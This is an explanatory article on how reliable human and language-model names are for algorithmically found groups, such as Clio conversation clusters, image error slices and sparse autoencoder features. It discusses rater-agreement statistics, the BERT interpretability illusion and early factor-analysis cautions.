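# How reliable are human labels for machine-discovered clusters of AI behavior?

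## What does it mean to name a group that a machine found?

Cluster labeling means giving a short name to a set of examples that an algorithm grouped without instructions about what they should have in common. Researchers who study AI systems depend on it because they have far more material than anyone can review: millions of conversations with a chatbot, thousands of images that a vision model got wrong, hundreds of thousands of patterns of activity inside a language model. After an algorithm sorts the material into groups, a person or, increasingly, a language model looks at some examples from each group and writes a name such as "flattery" or "plural nouns". From then on, people mostly work with the name. They use it to count examples, and a company may use it to decide which fault to fix.

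The algorithm only groups examples under a number, and the labeler names the group. How far the name can be trusted depends on what the labeler saw and on what readers take the name to mean.

### From examples to a name

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn what people use its assistant Claude for without having staff read their chats. A language model first summarizes each conversation in a sentence or two, for example by stating what the user asked for. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Then k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the summaries into k groups. It places k centers among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until little changes.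 Claude 3.5 Sonnet then names each group. It receives 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 summaries outside the group that are closest to its center, along with an instruction to write a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the two sets.

Clio's namer sees only summaries of conversations, and those summaries depend on the question the analysts chose. Asking about topic groups the conversations differently than asking about prompting style. The names also affect later analysis, because Clio embeds the names and descriptions of the small groups to build larger categories. The finding that web and mobile app development accounts for over 10% of a million Claude conversations is about one of those larger categories.

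Developers of image models use similar methods to look for patterns in a model's errors. A slice discovery algorithm takes a trained model and a set of images with known answers, and returns slices, which are groups of images on which the model makes many errors and which ideally share a theme. The algorithm in *Domino* (2022) clusters images using the model's errors and embeddings that put pictures and text in the same space. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the example of a practitioner who runs such an algorithm on dash-cam photographs for a self-driving car, looks over a slice, and writes that the model misses stop signs in snow. The company can then gather more snowy footage or delay the launch in snowy regions. If the description is wrong, the company works on a problem the model doesn't have, and the fix may make the model worse on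 other images. Johnson and colleagues call such a description a hypothesis, and the participants in their study wrote theirs after seeing the 20 top-ranked images of each slice.

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are computed from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text at each layer. Single entries in these lists, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, which works because only a few concepts are present at a time. An SAE is a small network trained with the aim of recovering these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector h = σ(Wx + b), where σ typically sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ of x as a weighted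 sum of directions, one for each entry of h. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, so that nearly all of h is zero for any given text. Without this penalty or a similar constraint, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the network could copy the original dimensions into the first few entries of h and leave the rest empty. Each entry with its direction is a feature, and the feature's group is the set of texts on which that entry is above zero.

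A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activations only approximately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. A feature's label therefore describes part of an approximation of the model's activations.

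Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use such labels to explain a detector's verdicts on AI-written text, so that an instructor or journal editor could inspect them. For each feature, they sampled ten documents across its range of activity, including none, cut each to a snippet around the most active word, and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write a description of at most 20 words. They kept the features whose descriptions passed an automatic score and trained a simple classifier on those features. The detector explains a verdict by listing the features that contributed most, with their descriptions. A student accused of handing in a chatbot's essay would read those descriptions as the reasons for the accusation.

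In all of these cases, people also decide how many groups there will be. Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the dataset, and they describe the types of conversation as a continuum without clear gaps, so the choice of k partly determines where a group's borders fall. Johnson and colleagues asked each algorithm for four slices per type of object. The builder of an SAE sets the size of its dictionary before training. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) argues that labeling then locks in this decision, leaving a flat dictionary that shows little about how its entries relate. With twice as many groups, some of the named groups would split and need other names.

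### Four claims in one label

Suppose an analyst clusters 10,000 conversations and reads the 20 closest to the center of one group of 200. The analyst names the group "flattery", meaning that the assistant praises the user more than the user deserves. A colleague who reads the name in a report can interpret it in at least four ways.

On the most modest reading, the label means that the 20 conversations contain flattery. Anyone can check this by reading them, and the labeler often has no evidence for a stronger claim.

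The colleague may instead take "flattery" as a rule for membership, so that the group contains all conversations with flattery and no others. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, apply this reading to a single neuron. They treat an explanation as the claim that the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to the set of strings that the explanation denotes. Testing the rule requires inputs the labeler never saw, some that fit the name and some that don't. For a neuron with the label "years between 2000 and 2003", they propose trying those four years alongside strings such as "pizza" and "$5.75". Even this label, which is much less vague than "flattery", needs interpreting, since English leaves open whether "between" includes the end points. Huang and colleagues decide that it does, and remark that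 explanations "often need their own explanations".

A stronger reading is that a name describes what the feature does inside the model. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a description can state what makes a component active or what happens once it is active. These can differ because a model may encode information that it never uses. Testing what a component does requires an intervention. Huang and colleagues take a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace a neuron's activation with the value it has for a different input, and see whether the answer changes to match. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that Pythia-70m, a small language model, has more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the form of the verb when altered. For the surplus features, "plural nouns" correctly describes when they are active, but it would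 be a mistake to infer that they control agreement. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) find that most automated measures of label quality are still correlational rather than based on interventions. A cluster of conversations has no activation to alter, so a claim about why the assistant flatters would need a different experiment, such as one that varies the users' requests.

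Lastly, the name "the flattery group" suggests that there is only one such group. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had named by hand and found only 235 different names, with "plural nouns" used for 101 features. All 101 labels may be accurate, but they don't tell the features apart. McCann advises reading "the model uses a plural-nouns feature" as "the model uses one of the features that carry this name". To show that a name singles out one feature, a researcher has to compare that feature with its closest neighbors.

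How much this matters depends on the grouping method. K-means puts each conversation in exactly one group, so a name that perfectly identified one group's members would fit no conversation in any other group. Two SAE features can be active on the same texts, so even a perfect name may fit several features.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the twenty conversations the analyst read support only the modest one. Sharkey and colleagues say researchers should treat a description as a hypothesis until they have tested it, and that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in work on the internals of models.

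### Precision and recall

The membership claim is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose the analyst now reads all 10,000 conversations and finds flattery in 250 of them, of which 150 lie in the group and 100 elsewhere. The precision of the label is the share of conversations fitting it that belong to the group, 150 out of 250, or 60%. Its recall is the share of the group that fits the label, 150 out of 200, or 75%. Both treat the name as a prediction of membership, as Huang and colleagues do for neurons. Other names for the same 200 conversations would do better on one measure and worse on the other:

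| Name | Fit the name, of 10,000 | Of those, in the group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flattery about the user's writing" | 110 | 100 | 91% | 50% |
| "Flattery" | 250 | 150 | 60% | 75% |
| "Friendly tone" | 1,900 | 190 | 10% | 95% |

The 20 central conversations that the analyst originally read might fit all three names. If so, the analyst had no basis for choosing one, and "friendly tone" would have looked as good as the other two even though it also describes 1,710 conversations outside the group.

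A check that looks only inside the groups has the same weakness. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters by hand and judged that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong under its title. That is a good recall, about 97%, but the reviewers did not measure precision because they did not count conversations in other clusters that also fit the title. They judged 96% of the titles accurate for clusters of conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The most common fault in the rest was a title too generic about the type of harm, which is the "friendly tone" problem. Showing the namer 50 summaries from just outside the cluster is a sensible precaution against it.

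### Agreement between raters

A label is reliable if repeating the procedure, with another labeler or with other examples from the group, gives the same label. It is valid if it is true, in whichever of the four senses its user needs. Ten analysts who see the same 20 conversations from a group of 200 may all write "flattery" and be wrong about the other 180. If a group consists of flattering feedback on short stories, one analyst may name it "flattery" and another "feedback on short stories", and both names are true. Reliability is easier to measure than validity because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

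The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. Some of that agreement would occur even if each rater answered at random at their usual rate, and Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 groups is meaningful. Both say yes to 88 and no to 2, and they split on the remaining 10, five each way. Raw agreement is 90%. But each rater said yes 93 times, so by chance they would both say yes to 86.5% of the groups (0.93 × 0.93) and both say no to 0.5% (0.07 × 0.07). So pₑ is about 0.87, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If they had agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes, with the same ten splits, kappa would have been 0.80.

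Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. For example, in *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. They would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa was −0.011.

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) sets out both sides of the debate over whether this is a defect. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance from all the ratings, as though the raters had guessed every time. His alternative, AC1, gives 0.894 for the Bangla data and would give about 0.89 for the 100 groups. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to reach by any measure when nearly all the cases are alike. Kraemer's side has the stronger argument when the purpose is to tell meaningful groups from meaningless ones. Twelve of the 100 groups were rejected by at least one rater, but only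 two were rejected by both, so the raters' 90% agreement mostly reflects how often both said yes. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends reporting kappa together with the raw percentage and a measure such as AC1, which at least lets readers see the imbalance.

All of this assumes that raters choose from a fixed list of answers. Names are free text, and two people almost never write the same string, so someone has to decide which names count as the same before computing agreement. Under Johnson and colleagues' instructions, "black-and-white photos of giraffes" and "giraffes in greyscale" are synonyms, but "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" are not, since a child can stand next to broccoli without eating it. Two annotators applied these instructions to 120 pairs of descriptions. At least one of them called 48 pairs synonymous, and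 they disagreed on 22 of those 48. Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as the same if either annotator said so, which makes 40% of the pairs match. The figure would have been 22% if they had required both annotators to say so. These human judgments are themselves only moderately reliable, with a kappa between 0.57 and 0.59 based on those counts.

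## Do different people give the same group the same name?

How much people agree about a group depends on what they are asked to do. Judging whether a group has any pattern is easier than choosing its name from a list, and writing a name from scratch leaves the most room for disagreement. Researchers have measured agreement on all three tasks, but with very different material, and their headline figures sometimes measure something other than agreement on a group's name.

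### Is there a pattern at all?

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to sort about 210,000 words from news sentences into 1,000 groups, based on the vectors that the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, computes for them. Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen groups. They saw each group as a word cloud, could read the sentences its words came from, and answered "Is the cluster meaningful?" with yes, no or "don't know". Meaningful groups included one of places in Germany and one of words ending in "-est".

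On average the annotators matched the final answer for 91.7% of the groups, but Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for any number of raters, was only 0.61. This is another example of the kappa paradox, since the final answer was yes for 87% of the groups and chance alone would produce about 79% agreement. The annotators also judged whether a group could merge with its nearest relative into a larger meaningful group. They agreed less often on that question, 82.1% of the time, but kappa was slightly higher at 0.64 because the answers were more mixed.

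Even the 0.61 probably overstates how well the annotators agreed with each other. Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with the consolidated answer, which the annotators' own answers had helped to determine, rather than with the other annotators. The three annotators differed from the consolidated answer on 8.5%, 7.9% and 8.5% of the groups. If that answer was the majority's and nobody chose "don't know", about 25% of the groups had one dissenter. Two of the three pairs of annotators disagree on each of those groups, so any two annotators would agree on about 83% of all the groups, and kappa between them would be roughly 0.2.

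Annotators who answered yes also named the group, for example "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and could reuse names from earlier rounds. The agreement figures cover only the yes-or-no judgments, so they don't measure whether the three annotators would have written the same name. Some groups would have been hard to name consistently. Two neighboring groups both consisted of decimal numbers, and annotators had to read the sentences to see that one held percentages and the other sums of money. An annotator who skipped the sentences could call both groups "decimal numbers" and still be right that each was meaningful.

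### Choosing from a list

In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) clustered 15,000 papers in each of four fields and had ChatGPT name the clusters. Annotators then saw the titles of a cluster's most prominent papers and journals and chose from four names, ChatGPT's name for that cluster and its names for three others in the same field. Two annotators, both from the research team, judged the same 50 plant biology clusters and chose the same name for 38 of them (76%). Two people guessing at random would agree on a quarter of the clusters, so kappa is roughly 0.68.

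The quiz was easier because the wrong names came from randomly chosen clusters, not the most similar ones. Annotators could also pick the right name by matching words, without understanding the subject. For example, one cluster was named "Plant Abscisic Acid Regulation and Dormancy Mechanisms", and two of the three paper titles shown contained the words "abscisic acid". The annotators reported relying on such matches mainly for an older style of label, a plain string of technical terms, but Murray and colleagues note that word matching helped with this name too.

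*DISCOVER* (Karpekov, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement in a study of smart homes. The study clustered readings from motion, door and temperature sensors in three homes, with 20 clusters per home. Two raters watched floor-plan replays of the five most typical sequences of 20 readings from each cluster and picked a label for each sequence from a drop-down menu, for example "movement near fridge". Although the raters had no experience with such data, kappa between them was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.87 in the three homes.

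Those figures measure agreement about single replays, but a cluster's name has to cover all of its replays. Each cluster received ten labels, two for each of five replays, and kappa across all ten was only 0.60 to 0.63. Two people watching the same replay rarely disagreed, so most of the drop must come from different replays in the same cluster receiving different labels. In one kitchen cluster, half of the labels were "movement near medicine cabinet" and the other half were "movement in kitchen". When Karpekov and colleagues merged such labels into broader categories, kappa across the ten rose to between 0.76 and 0.81. Kappa across all ten labels is the better measure of whether people would give a cluster the same name, because that requires the replays to be similar as well as the raters to agree.

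### Judging an explanation someone else wrote

For SAE features, researchers more often ask people to rate a finished explanation. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that describes what text activates a feature, what words the model becomes more likely to produce when the feature is amplified, and how the two are connected. For example, if a feature activates on "cat" and "kitten" and makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely, the connection is that mentions of cats lead to affectionate language. Two researchers who knew SAEs well rated the system's explanations for 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the system's own scores.

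The raters agreed closely on how plausible the connection was, with a weighted kappa of 0.841 on a five-point scale. The weighting counts a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of one point counts a sixteenth as much as a gap of four. This suits a rating scale, but it means the figure can't be compared directly with an ordinary kappa. Liu and colleagues also report an ordinary kappa of 0.826 for whether each explanation passed by scoring at least 4. The raters agreed on 92.5% of those decisions. The choice of features helped, because the 40 explanations deliberately included ones with low, middling and high scores, so passes and failures were much more balanced than the yeses and noes for BERT.

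The same two people agreed less when they had to say what kind of connection it was. They chose among "equivalent" (input and output express the same concept), "shift" (the concepts differ but are related) and "break" (no established relation). They agreed on 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.576. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 29% by chance. Chance agreement would have been at least a third if both had used the three categories at the same rates, so one must have used some categories more often than the other did.

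One of Liu and colleagues' main findings is that input and output are not equivalent in 70.7% of 215 features. That figure depends on a distinction that two specialists drew differently for 12 of 40 features. A language model made the classifications and the researchers reviewed them. The distinction is hard to draw in some of the published examples. A feature active on construction materials that promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as equivalent, while a feature active on legal citations that promotes "statutes" and "enacted" counts as a shift. A reader could reasonably classify both as equivalent or both as shifts.

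### Writing a name from scratch

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gave people the most freedom. Their heat maps showed which parts of a photograph mattered to each decision made by a network that recognizes bird species. Five annotators received about 1,500 of these maps, covering 12 species. They sorted the maps into their own groups, named the groups, and left out any maps that looked like noise.

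Because the annotators made the groups themselves, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues could separate disagreement about groups from disagreement about names. The annotators largely agreed on which maps deserved a name. In an average pair, both annotators named 79% of the maps that either one named. The researchers then matched one annotator's groups with the other's to maximize overlap, and 78% of the jointly named maps fell into matched groups. Only 57% of the maps in matched groups had names with the same meaning, such as "beak" and "nose". Multiplying 78% by 57% shows that two annotators put about 44% of the maps they both named into matched groups with equivalent names.

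Agreement on names varied by species. Names were equivalent for 98% of the matched maps of red-winged blackbirds but only 35% of those of black-capped vireos. For the vireos, agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from none to complete. The researchers concluded that the exact meanings of the names "should not be trusted" to carry over from one annotator to another.

Agreement was higher under a looser standard, which counts two names as compatible if one describes part of what the other describes, as with "wing" and "wing and eye". By that standard, 97.8% of the matched maps had compatible names, which shows that annotators seldom contradicted each other. But "flattery" and "friendly tone" would also be compatible, and a company that counts conversations by name would get very different totals from the two.

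### Does agreement fall as the question opens up?

| What raters decided | Options | Raw agreement | Kappa | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a group is meaningful | Yes, no, don't know | 92%, with the final answer | 0.61 | Dalvi and colleagues |
| Whether an explanation is plausible | Pass or fail | 92.5% | 0.83 | Liu and colleagues |
| How a feature's input and output relate | Three types | 70% | 0.58 | Liu and colleagues |
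| Which name fits a cluster | Four names | 76% | About 0.68, if chance is 25% | Murray and colleagues |
| What happens in one replay | Long menu | Not given | 0.85 to 0.89 | Karpekov and colleagues |
| What happens across a cluster's replays | Long menu | Not given | 0.60 to 0.63 | Karpekov and colleagues |
| What to call a group | Free text | 57% equivalent, in matched groups | Not given | Hamidi-Haines and colleagues |

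Raw agreement tends to fall as people get more freedom in how they answer, from above 90% with two or three simple answers to 57% with free names. The 40% match that Johnson and colleagues found between descriptions of error slices would extend the trend. Kappa doesn't follow this trend, since its highest value came from a long menu of answers and one of its lowest from a yes-or-no question.

Both patterns across studies are weak evidence because the studies differ in many ways. A person walking to the bathroom is easier to recognize than the theme of 150 botany papers. Liu and colleagues chose explanations of varied quality, which tends to raise kappa, while Dalvi and colleagues drew groups at random and got mostly yeses. Some raters were specialists, and others had never seen such data before. A proper answer would require asking the same people about the same groups in all the formats,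 which none of these studies did.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the raters and the material stay the same. In these comparisons, agreement falls when the answer has to be more specific. The two SAE researchers agreed more about whether a connection was plausible than about its type. The smart-home raters agreed more on "movement in kitchen" than on "movement near fridge", and the bird annotators nearly always chose compatible names, but often at different levels of detail. Open questions probably lower agreement largely because they let each person choose how specific to be. If so, instructions that fix the level of detail should restore some of the agreement without giving raters a list of answers to choose from.

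### When there is only one rater

Some well-known evidence about features comes from a single person. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), an early and influential study of SAEs, one annotator scored how interpretable features and neurons were without knowing which was which. The features scored much higher.

Blinding makes this comparison fairer because the annotator couldn't favor features out of loyalty to the method. A generous or strict annotator would also treat both sets of features the same way, so the difference between the scores is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. But a single rater can't show whether anyone else would see the same patterns or describe them in the same words. A statement such as "most features are interpretable" depends on where that rater draws the line, and there is no second rater for comparison. In the study by Liu and colleagues,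 two researchers used the categories "equivalent", "shift" and "break" at different rates, which would not have been visible if either had worked alone. Having the same person rate everything again a month later would measure that person's consistency, but not whether other people agree.

### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow, so most studies of features now use a language model as the judge and check it against people on a small sample. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pass decisions matched those of the two researchers on 38 and 37 of the 40 features. The researchers matched each other on 37, so the model agreed with each of them at least as often as they agreed with each other. On the full five-point scale, the model's agreement was a little lower, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers, compared with 0.87 between them.

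Forty features is a small sample, though, and a match on 38 of them is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 99%. When GPT-5.6-Sol scored the explanations from the larger set of 250 features, using the same evidence and instructions, it agreed with DeepSeek on only 80.4% of the pass decisions. The average score in that set was 4, exactly the pass mark, so many explanations were presumably borderline, while the human sample covered the whole range. A judge that handles clear cases well may be much less reliable near the pass mark. DeepSeek also had an advantage over any outside judge, because the system had revised its explanations in response to DeepSeek's scores.

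When people name groups in their own words, comparing the names requires a judge to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe features and had a language model compare each new description with an existing one from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The judge scored similarity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and agreed with human judgments 81.25% of the time. That agreement is high enough to compare two labeling methods on thousands of features, as long as the difference between the methods is large and the judge's mistakes don't favor one of them.

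The comparison also treats the existing description as the right answer. The judge lowers a new description's mark whenever it departs from the old one, even when the new one is better, so a high mark means agreement with an earlier labeler. Li and colleagues checked the assumption with a second measure, the simulation score, which is the correlation between a feature's real activations and those a language model predicts from the description. The best new descriptions scored 0.456 and the existing ones 0.433.

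### Shared examples and shared errors

Human raters can also make the same errors as each other, because in most of these studies they look at the same few examples. Murray and colleagues found that the titles of the most-cited papers in a cluster often misrepresented it. In one cluster of cancer research, heart-related terms were common across the papers but missing from the top titles. Two annotators who saw only those titles would probably both choose a name that didn't mention the heart, and their agreement would count as evidence for that name.

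SAE features can produce the same error with evidence that looks even more convincing. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that appears to respond to words starting with "s" but stays inactive on "short" and "small", because more specific features respond to those words instead. The top examples include only words that activate the feature, so adding more raters can't reveal the exceptions.

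Statistical methods for combining raters don't solve this problem. In sleep medicine, for example, experts differ a lot when they mark arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, built a reference standard by grouping experts' marks that lay close together in time. An algorithm then jointly estimated the probability that each group was a real event and the reliability of each expert. Experts are rated as more reliable when they mark probable events, and an event becomes more probable when reliable experts mark it. The method assumes that the experts judge independently, and Kraft and colleagues warn that this may not hold. If everyone at one hospital has learned to overlook the same faint signal, the algorithm will rate them all as reliable.

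Their experiment also shows how agreement can rise for reasons other than better judgment. Eight sleep specialists agreed with one another more when they saw an AI system's suggestions. Their scores also improved, but they were scored against the standard used to train the AI, so the improvement alone doesn't show whether they moved closer to the truth or to the AI.

Agreement between raters would be more informative if each rater saw a different random sample from the group. If they still chose the same name, their agreement couldn't be the result of one unrepresentative set of examples. Each sample would have to include weak members as well as typical ones. For a feature like "starts with s", it would also need words that start with s but don't activate the feature.

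## Do people find patterns in groups that have none?

Two annotators can agree that a group is meaningful even when nothing connects its examples. Researchers can measure how often this happens by mixing in groups of randomly chosen examples and counting how many the annotators call meaningful. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using the same language model that Dalvi and colleagues studied.

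### The BERT experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a special token at the start, which are often used as a summary of the sentence. They treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron. A neuron's top examples in a collection were the ten sentences with the highest values at that position.

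Bolukbasi and colleagues did the same for random directions. A random direction is a vector v of 768 random numbers, and a sentence with activations x gets the score x · v, a weighted sum of its activations. A neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. BERT's training does not single out a random direction, so there is no reason to expect one to represent a concept. For comparison, they also drew sets of ten sentences at random.

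Two annotators from the research team judged whether each set of ten sentences contained a pattern and marked the sentences that showed it. Any shared property counted as a pattern, including a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Split |
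|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences, or about half. Annotators made 58 individual judgments of these sets and saw a pattern in 19 of them (33%). The 33% rate is the more relevant error rate when one person names groups alone.

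The rate falls to 14%, or four of 29 sets, when two annotators must both find a pattern, though not necessarily the same one. Even that agreement may be coincidence, since two people who each said yes to a third of the sets regardless of content would both say yes to about three of the 29. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest instead that some topics are so common in a collection that they turn up in random samples. Four sets are too few to tell these explanations apart, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 32%.

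People still found patterns far more often in top examples than in random sentences. The patterns in top examples covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for the random sets in which people saw a pattern. Surprisingly, random directions did as well as neurons.

### Neuron 221

Each result in the table comes from a single collection, so the 80% doesn't show whether a neuron's pattern would stay the same in other text. Neuron 221's pattern changed between collections. Its top examples on Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In the Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a new stadium for Everton football club. In the novels, they were sentences about characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

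An analyst who saw only the Quora questions would have had good reason to label neuron 221 "questions about song meanings". Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. That average also rises when two annotators see different patterns in the same ten sentences, so it doesn't measure only how much meanings changed between collections. But the researchers say that many other neurons behaved like neuron 221.

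### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing patterns partly to the collections, each of which covers a narrow slice of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy from the sentence's 768 numbers alone, so the collections lie in mostly separate regions of BERT's space. A direction's top examples in each collection are the sentences at the far edge of that collection's region, so there is little reason to expect the top examples from the novels to resemble those from the Quora questions.

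This explains why the patterns change, but not why they appear at all. The researchers' explanation is that BERT puts similar sentences near each other. Ten sentences at the edge of a region are often close neighbors, so they tend to share a topic or structure, whichever direction was used to find them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a direction's top examples are simply neighbors of one another in the full space. For each direction, they compared the similarities among its top examples with the similarities between each top example and its ten nearest neighbors. If the top examples are simply neighbors, the two distributions should overlap. The overlap, measured from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the others. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), although it was clear in only two of the four collections when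 each was analyzed separately. The researchers conclude that the patterns come primarily from local similarity, but overlaps this small better support the weaker claim that local similarity contributes to them.

A few unusual sentences also appear in the top examples of many neurons. On Quora, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. As a result, annotators found nested quotation marks in the top examples of several neurons and math equations in those of several others. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of questions.

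The last cause is the annotators. The six of them found, on average, from fewer than 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per set. They didn't all judge the same sets, which may explain some of the gap, but a nearly threefold difference suggests that some people need much less evidence to see a pattern. They also knew the collection, so they may have had a theme in mind before they began reading.

### True of the examples, false of the neuron

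Only the annotators' errors involve seeing something that isn't there. The songs, dates and briefcases do appear in the sentences. "Questions about song meanings" accurately describes neuron 221's top examples on Quora, but not what activates the neuron in general.

Sometimes a narrower label would be correct. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more common along a direction from any starting point, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only in the region that one dataset occupies. For a dataset-level concept, a label such as "song questions, on Quora" could be accurate. Other patterns are only local, meaning that the sentences form a cluster but no direction leads steadily toward more of them. A label for that direction would be wrong even if it were limited to one dataset.

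The researchers did find signs of global concepts. They divided each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in single collections, and for 1.9% in all four at once, where chance would produce almost none. Some neurons therefore respond to something consistent across very different text. Ten top examples are a poor way to find out what it is, because sentences touch on many concepts and may share one unrelated to the neuron.

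The right baseline depends on what a label is meant to show. Random sentences test whether a neuron's top examples have something in common, and the neurons easily beat that baseline. But to show that BERT stores concepts in single neurons, the comparison should be with random directions, and the neurons did no better than those. With so few sets, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points.

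The result also doesn't carry over to all neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the output of BERT's last layer and looked only informally at two earlier ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined neurons inside a language model's MLP layers, where each value passes separately through a nonlinear function. They found that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used them to trace how a model computes its answers. A direction's label may therefore be more reliable in one part of a model than in another.

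### Names for random numbers

Psychologists met the same problem decades earlier in factor analysis, a method that summarizes many correlated measurements with a few underlying factors. The method produces loadings, which show how strongly each measurement is related to each factor. The analyst names a factor by reading the measurements with the highest loadings, much as a labeler names a cluster by reading its top examples.

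In *On the interpretation of factor analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) found it easy to name factors derived from random numbers. They took the numbers from a published table, attached trait names to them, and at first presented them as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. A standard analysis produced nine factors that summarized 71% of the variance. They named one factor "social leadership" because it combined warm, active, enthusiastic and ambitious. They named another "fascism", which was made up of insensitive, undemocratic and responsible.

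The 71% is less impressive than it sounds, because the method almost guarantees a high figure. The usual rule was to keep every factor that accounted for more variance than a single trait. Twenty factors together account for all the variance of 20 traits, so the average factor accounts for one trait's worth, and in any real sample some factors account for more. Nine such factors must explain more than 9/20 of the variance, or 45%. Accidental correlations in a sample of only 50 people push the figure higher.

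Armstrong and Soelberg showed that meaningless factors can be given plausible names. They knew their data were random, so they didn't measure how often an unsuspecting analyst would be fooled. Analysts at the time could rarely have told that a factor was meaningless, since 30 of the 46 published factor analyses that Armstrong and Soelberg examined reported no measure of reliability.

A year earlier, *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) had tried the method on data with a real and known structure. A fictional analyst, Tom Swift, measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways, including volume, weight and surface area. Five of the measurements (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) contain all the information. Swift's analysis yields three factors, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. They account for 90.7% of the variance, but they are not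 the dimensions Armstrong used to build the data.

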